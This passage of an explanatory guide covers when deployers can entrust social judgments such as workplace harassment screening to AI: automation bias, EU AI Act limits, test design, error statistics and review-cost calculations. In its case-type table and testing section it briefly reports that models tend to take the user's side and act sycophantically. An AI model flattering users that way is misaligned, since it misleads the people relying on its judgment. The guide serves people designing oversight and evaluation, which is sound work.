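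Another approach is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that these techniques reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But *Is That Clear?* notes that people tend to dislike methods that make them deliberate, even when the methods work. A company that chose its review process based on what its reviewers prefer might therefore drop the most effective one.

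It also doesn't work everywhere. In one of the few such tests on a judgment about people, 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent, and three versions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still gave up correct answers.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, compared showing clinicians the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than those using conventional resources, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be chance, so neither is clearly better for accuracy. But recording the reviewer's own judgment first lets an organization count how often the AI's advice corrected a mistake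 and how often it caused one. The two kinds of error among the physicians were separated this way.

### Reviewers who never learn the answer

Those counts require knowing the correct answer. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that physicians often never hear whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. In their experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Although all the advice was sound, participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of it over time.

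Some of those participants used an AI that gave no advice on randomly chosen decisions. This made self-described experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, apparently because constantly weighing advice against their own opinion had tired them. People with little confidence in their own expertise tended to accept less of it. An AI that passes difficult cases to a person may therefore change how that person treats the rest of its advice.

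Feedback on social judgments is even less reliable. A recruiter may learn that a new employee was a poor choice, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. A customer whom a chatbot misreads may leave without complaining. User ratings don't solve this, since users can reward flattery. A reviewer could therefore approve the same kind of mistake for years and take the lack of complaints as proof of good judgment.

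## How can a deployer decide which social judgments to entrust to an AI?

A deployer can decide whether to entrust an AI with each type of case by comparing the harm the AI's mistakes would cause with the drawbacks of human review. For each type, the deployer needs to know how often the AI and the human reviewers are wrong on its own cases. A system that is right 96 percent of the time overall may still be wrong on a quarter of the cases that depend on irony or on what somebody knew. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system for each type of case as much as its measured accuracy on that type warrants.

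The procedure has six steps:

1. Check whether the law allows the use, and on what conditions.
2. Divide the cases into types by what the system has to understand about people.
3. Build a test for each type from the organization's own cases.
4. Measure how often the AI and the reviewers are wrong on each type.
5. Set a rule for which cases go to a person.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model or its instructions.

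An invented company that wants to screen workplace messages for harassment will serve as the main example.

### Check what the law allows

Some uses are illegal no matter how accurate the system is. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages.

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, posture and the way someone types. These are some of the Commission's examples:

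| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call center tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition | Yes |
| A call center tracks its customers' anger through their voices | No |
| An employer uses emotion recognition on job applicants | Yes |
| Software infers the mood of a team from its video calls | Yes |
| An employer uses emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression | Yes |
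| A system detects a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | No, because fatigue isn't an emotion |
| A system infers emotions from the content of a written text | No |

Software is allowed to detect that an employee is smiling, but inferring from the smile that she is happy counts as emotion recognition. The Act justifies the ban partly by the limited reliability of such systems, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

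The harassment screen reads only text, so it falls outside the ban. If the company extended it to recorded calls and looked for anger in employees' voices, the ban would probably apply.

It is less clear whether an employer may use biometric data to infer what employees intend to do. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering both. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* considers the question open and gives the example of software that infers from an employee's face in video calls that she plans to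 resign. A cautious employer would treat such software as banned.

A use that the ban doesn't cover may still break data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several data protection rules by using AI to recognize the emotions of customers and employees. The authority ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded voices.

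### High-risk uses and their conditions

The AI Act allows "high-risk" uses under strict conditions. These uses include emotion recognition from biometric data, wherever it is legal, and monitoring or evaluating workers' behavior. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts "patterns of interaction with colleagues" as such behavior, so the harassment screen would probably be high-risk. The draft excludes systems with purely medical or safety purposes, but the company could hardly use that exception if the screen reported individual workers to the personnel department.

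The company can't avoid the category by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that this exemption doesn't cover profiling, such as automatically evaluating a person's reliability or behavior.

A different design might avoid the high-risk category, because the draft excludes systems that support workers and report problems only to them. The company could privately warn senders that a message may hurt someone. This would prevent some careless remarks, but the company would learn nothing about deliberate harassment.

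The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that are already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Act, lists what deployers will have to do. Among other things, they must

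- follow the supplier's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and notify the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
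- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

Since August 2026, deployers of legally permitted emotion recognition systems have had to meet transparency requirements. All deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 regulation no longer requires them to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. Only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so buyers can't yet use the full set to compare suppliers.

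A company that meets the oversight requirement has a qualified reviewer, but it also has to measure whether the reviewer improves the decisions, because experiments on human review have had mixed results.

### Divide the cases by what the system must understand

A case type is a group of cases that make the same demand on social understanding and whose error rate the organization measures separately. Most organizations already sort their cases by topic or department, but this is a poor guide to social difficulty. Two complaints about the same late delivery can differ completely if one customer is being sarcastic. Published capability profiles can suggest where to draw the lines, and so can the research on where models fail:

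| What the system has to understand | Example in a workplace message | Reason to measure it separately |
|---|---|---|
| What someone openly says | A direct threat | Leading models handle clearly written text well |
| Whether someone means it | "Great job, as always", sent after a mistake | Models recognize irony in test stories, but here it may depend on how two colleagues usually talk |
| What someone knew | A joke about divorce, sent to a colleague who has just separated | Models often judge people as if they knew what the reader knows |
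| What someone could see | A photo that shows who was looking at whom | Models often misjudge gaze and viewpoint |
| What the other side would say | A complaint that tells only one person's story | Models tend to take the user's side |

A type of case is useful only if a person or software can recognize it before the decision. For example, ordinary software can find "replies to someone who has complained about the sender before", so a deployer can send those to human review. That type is less precise than "messages that the AI gets wrong", which would be ideal for human review but which nobody can pick out in advance.

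Each type also needs its own test cases, so an organization can't realistically test dozens of types. It can start with a few broad ones and split a type when test results show that the AI does much better on some of its cases than on others. For example, if the AI is wrong on 5 percent of sarcastic messages and 40 percent of messages that depend on what the sender knew, a combined error rate of 22 percent overstates the errors on the first group and understates them on the second.

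### Build tests from local cases

The best test cases are those whose outcome the organization has since learned. In a closed harassment complaint, for example, an investigation may have established what the sender knew and how the recipient took the message. Another advantage is that the AI's developer is unlikely to have trained the model on these cases. But people complain about some messages and silently put up with others, so closed complaints aren't typical of messages in general. The organization also needs a random sample of ordinary messages, and could ask some of the recipients how they understood them.

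Perturbation tests are useful when a company has few cases, because each case yields several tests. The company takes a real message, removes the names, and writes one version with a small change that should alter the verdict and another with a change that shouldn't. Suppose Tom writes to Priya, "At least you'll have your evenings free now", the week after her separation. In the original, Tom is referring to a training course he thinks she has finished. In the altered version, she told him about the separation that morning. The company's policy treats a deliberate insult differently from a blunder, so the verdict should change. It shouldn't change if the message arrives on a Thursday instead of a Tuesday, or if Tom and Priya swap names.

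The system should get credit only if it judges both versions correctly. A model that always answers that the sender didn't know would be right about half of the individual messages but none of the pairs. SimpleToM and the faux pas test lack this safeguard.

The test should also have the system do what it will do in real use. A bank, for example, should have its chatbot answer a customer whose card is blocked and check whether the reply tells her about the block, rather than ask the chatbot what the customer knows. The test should use the same model version, instructions and interface as the deployed system, since Klem and Peters found that the same models can be much more sycophantic in one interface than in another.

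Reviewers should take the test too, on the same types of case and under normal working conditions. If they will normally see the AI's suggestion, they should see it in the test, because it can influence their answers.

### How many test cases are enough?

A manager who tries a system on 20 difficult messages and finds no mistakes may think it is safe. If the system's true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of $n$ correct answers in a row is

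$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This probability falls to 5 percent when $np$ is about 3, so after $n$ trials without a mistake, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the result is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a mistake | Error rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 150 | about 2% |
| 300 | about 1% |

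If a system makes no errors in 20 test cases, the exact 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is 13.9 percent. A system that gets one in seven cases wrong would still get all 20 right about one time in 20.

The cases must also be independent. Twenty versions of one conversation are closer to a single trial than to 20, because a system that misunderstands the conversation may fail them all.

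If the system does make mistakes, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured error rate. With 25 mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate probably lies between about 17 and 33 percent. How precise the estimate has to be depends on the decision. If the company would accept any rate below 15 percent, one mistake in 50 cases is enough to approve a type, since the true rate is then very unlikely to exceed 9 percent. A type with a true error rate of 14 percent would take thousands of cases to settle, but a wrong decision about it would also cost little.

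The company should sample each type separately. If only one message in ten is difficult, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 difficult ones, which is again too few.

### When does review pay?

For each type, let $p$ be the AI's error rate, $h$ the reviewer's error rate, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of reviewing one case. If the AI decides alone, a case costs $pL$ on average. If a person reviews it and makes the final decision, it costs $c$ for the reviewer's time plus $hL$ for the reviewer's mistakes. The deployer should automate when

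$$pL < c + hL$$

Dividing by $L$ gives the break-even error rate:

$$p < h + \frac{c}{L}$$

Review is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer's error rate is lower than the AI's by more than $c/L$. It is rarely worthwhile when errors do little harm. When errors are very harmful, $c/L$ is close to zero, so the decision depends only on whether the AI or the reviewer is wrong more often.

The rule assumes that an error costs the same whoever makes it and whichever way it goes. In practice, missing a case of harassment and accusing an innocent person have different costs. The deployer can then replace $pL$ with

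$$p_{\text{miss}}L_{\text{miss}} + p_{\text{false}}L_{\text{false}}$$

and do the same for the reviewer. Suppose that a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 5, because a flag leads only to a short conversation. A review costs 2, and reviewers miss 2.5 percent and wrongly flag 2.5 percent, so each reviewed message costs about 3.4. An AI that misses 2 percent and wrongly flags 23 percent costs about 2.2 per message and should work alone. An AI that misses 23 percent and wrongly flags 2 percent costs 11.6 and needs review. Both are wrong 25 percent of the time.

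### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The company screens 10,000 messages, of which 9,000 are plain. The other 1,000 turn on irony or on what the sender knew. The AI is wrong on 2 percent of the plain messages and 25 percent of the hard ones, which makes 180 + 250 = 430 errors, or 4.3 percent overall. Reviewers are wrong on 5 percent of either type. An error costs 20 and a review costs 2, so the break-even error rate is

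$$0.05 + \frac{2}{20} = 0.15$$

A manager who knew only the overall figure of 4.3 percent would let the AI decide everything. But while review costs 3 for any message, letting the AI decide alone costs 0.4 for a plain message and 5 for a hard one. The AI should therefore decide only the plain messages, and the hard ones should go to a person.

| Policy | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
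|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 430 | 8,600 | 0 | 8,600 |
| A person reviews everything | 500 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| A person reviews the hard messages | 230 | 4,600 | 2,000 | 6,600 |
| The same, but the company recognizes only 60% of the hard messages | 310 | 6,200 | 1,200 | 7,400 |

Reviewing every message costs the most and produces the most errors, because the reviewers are worse than the AI at the plain ones. Reviewing only the hard messages nearly halves the number of errors.

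The last row is more realistic, since irony is often hard to spot. Each hard message that reaches a reviewer saves 2, so missing 400 of them costs the company 800. That figure may be too low, because the calculation uses the same 25 percent error rate for all hard messages, and the ones that look plain could be the ones the AI misreads most often.

Each plain message sent to reviewers by mistake also costs the company 2.6, so review saves money only if at least 57 percent of the messages sent are hard. If the company finds 600 hard messages but also sends more than about 460 plain ones, it would do better not to use reviewers at all.

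The result also depends on the reviewers' skill. If they were wrong on 15 percent of the hard messages instead of 5 percent, reviewing one would cost 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 5, the same as leaving it to the AI. People may well find these messages harder than plain ones too, so the company should measure $h$ for each type.

A cost of 20 is probably too low for an error about harassment. At 200, the break-even rate falls from 15 to 6 percent, but the decision for each type stays the same, because the AI's error rates of 2 and 25 percent are still below and above it, respectively. Even when a deployer can't estimate the cost of an error exactly, every plausible estimate often leads to the same decision.

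### Can the AI decide which cases to pass on?

Deferral means passing a case from the AI to a person according to a rule fixed in advance. The rule can use facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether the recipient has complained about the sender before. It can also use the AI's own confidence, which researchers call selective prediction. The system gives each case $x$ a confidence score $s(x)$, decides the case itself if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, and defers it otherwise. Two figures describe the result:

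$$\text{coverage} = P\big(s(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective error} = P\big(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and selective error is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective error if the scores are informative. If the scores are also well calibrated, the system is right in 85 percent of the cases that it scores at 85 percent. The company could then use the cost rule directly and defer every case with a score below 85 percent, because its break-even error rate is 15 percent.

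An AI's stated confidence isn't a reliable enough guide to which social judgments to entrust to it, unless the deployer has tested how well that confidence predicts accuracy. The most confident answers from the decision model Jev were almost always right on one theory-of-mind benchmark, but on another, about a third of those answers were wrong.

Suppose the AI is at least 90 percent confident about 400 of the company's 1,000 hard messages, and the company lets it decide those 400.

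| | Error rate on the 400 confident answers | Cost of those 400 | Cost of reviewing the other 600 | Total for hard messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is informative | 8% | 640 | 1,800 | 2,440 |
| Confidence is uninformative | 25% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3,800 |

Reviewing all the hard messages costs 3,000, so selective prediction saves 560 in one case and loses 800 in the other. The company can find out which case applies by measuring the error rate among confident answers for each type. If no threshold brings that rate clearly below the break-even rate, a person should handle all messages of that type.

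A deployer can also find uncertain cases by asking the AI the same question several times or in different words. This catches answers that vary by chance but misses consistent mistakes. When de Haan and colleagues tested five systems on the story about the flower and the suitcase, all five gave the answer the researchers counted as wrong, so comparing their answers would not have flagged the case as uncertain.

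Sometimes the best alternative is to ask the person concerned. A chatbot that can't tell whether a customer has seen a letter can ask her. If asking takes time worth 0.5 and reduces the error rate to 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, which is lower than for either human review or the AI's guess in the worked example. Asking doesn't work when the person has a reason to lie, as someone accused of harassment might.

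A deferral rule also needs enough reviewers. If 1,000 cases arrive each month and reviewers can handle only 600, they will either rush or leave a backlog. The company should then send them the cases where human review is expected to save the most, and decide openly what happens to the rest.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Measuring an error rate requires correct answers, and reasonable people may disagree about the answers to social questions. Some of these questions are factual, such as whether Tom knew about Priya's separation, even if the facts are hard to establish. Others are matters of policy, such as whether a careless joke counts as harassment, and the company has to settle those before it can test the model on them. Otherwise it will in effect adopt whatever standard the model learned in training.

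Even with a clear policy, the people who label the test cases make mistakes, and these distort the results most when the AI is good. Suppose that a single reviewer with an error rate of 5 percent checks the AI on plain messages, where the AI's own error rate is 2 percent. If their mistakes are independent and there are only two possible verdicts, they will disagree on

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.068$$

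of the messages. The AI would appear to be wrong 6.8 percent of the time, more than three times its true rate, and the reviewer would be at fault in 72 percent of the disagreements. Someone else should therefore decide the disputed cases without knowing which verdict came from the AI. This still misses the cases in which the AI and the reviewer make the same mistake.

Careful reviewers will disagree about some cases even when they have all the facts. If the company labels these cases by majority vote, a system that matches the labels has shown only that it can predict the vote. The company should put these cases in a separate category and record how the reviewers split. If a verdict could harm someone, the company should leave the decision to a person who has the authority to make it and must give reasons.

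### Unequal errors across groups

An error rate that is acceptable for a type of message overall can be unacceptable for some of the people who send it. Suppose that 10 percent of the plain messages come from employees writing in a second language, and that the AI is wrong on 11 percent of their messages and 1 percent of everyone else's. The average is still 2 percent. Both groups' rates are below the break-even rate of 15 percent, so the cost rule would automate all of these messages, even though one group would suffer 11 times as many errors per message. The rule adds up costs without regard to who bears them. The deployer therefore needs a separate limit on the difference in error rates between groups, and discrimination law will impose one in some cases.

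Testing for such differences may require sensitive data, such as employees' ethnic origin or religion. Since July 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed deployers to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The deployer must also protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias.

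The company can therefore start with perturbation tests, which don't need sensitive data. It can change the names in a message to ones common in another ethnic group, or rewrite the message as a second-language speaker might, and check whether the verdict changes. These tests can show that the system treats equivalent messages differently, but not how often this happens in practice, because real groups also differ in what they write about and how they joke.

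### Harms without a price

The cost rule treats a wrong decision as a loss that money can measure. This is reasonable for a misdirected refund, but much less so when an employee loses her job and reputation over a misread joke, or when a chatbot misses the signs that a customer is suicidal.

Setting $L$ very high doesn't solve the problem, because the break-even rate falls toward $h$ as $L$ grows but never below it. If the AI is wrong less often than the reviewers, automation passes the rule however high $L$ is. This may be right if only accuracy matters. But an accused employee may also have an interest in explaining herself to someone who can change the decision, and in knowing who is responsible for it, and a more accurate system doesn't satisfy either interest.

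The screening can also do harm even when every verdict is correct. Employees who know that software reads all their messages may stop confiding in colleagues or criticizing their managers. This harm comes from the screening itself, so error rates don't measure it.

A deployer should therefore decide which judgments to reserve for people before it compares costs. The company screening messages for harassment might let the AI choose which ones a person reads first but never let it discipline anyone. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is one such limit. The technology's limited reliability is only one reason for the ban, which would still apply to a system that read emotions perfectly.

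### Retest after every change

Test results apply to the model and instructions that were tested. A new version may be better on average but worse at the judgment the deployer needs. GPT-5, for example, did worse than the older o1-preview on Gu and colleagues' questions about what people will do. But clearer instructions, like those in Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic, may improve a system enough to move some types of case from review to automation.

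The deployer should run the same test cases before and after a change and count how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If an update corrects 12 answers in a test of 200 but makes 10 others wrong, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, and the deployer has 10 new mistakes to examine. The deployer should also withhold some cases from the supplier and add new ones regularly, since a supplier that sees the test can train the model to pass it. It should ask for notice of updates too, because the supplier may otherwise replace the model without telling it.

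Between updates, people should check a random sample of the cases the AI decided alone. Otherwise the company will learn only about mistakes that someone complains about. The sample also shows whether the mix of cases is changing. If the share of hard messages doubled to 20 percent, the AI's overall error rate would rise from 4.3 to 6.6 percent even though it had become no worse at either type. The choice between the AI and reviewers would stay the same for each type, but the company would need twice as many reviewers. If the error rate within a type rises above the break-even rate, that type should go back to the reviewers until a new test shows that the AI can handle it.
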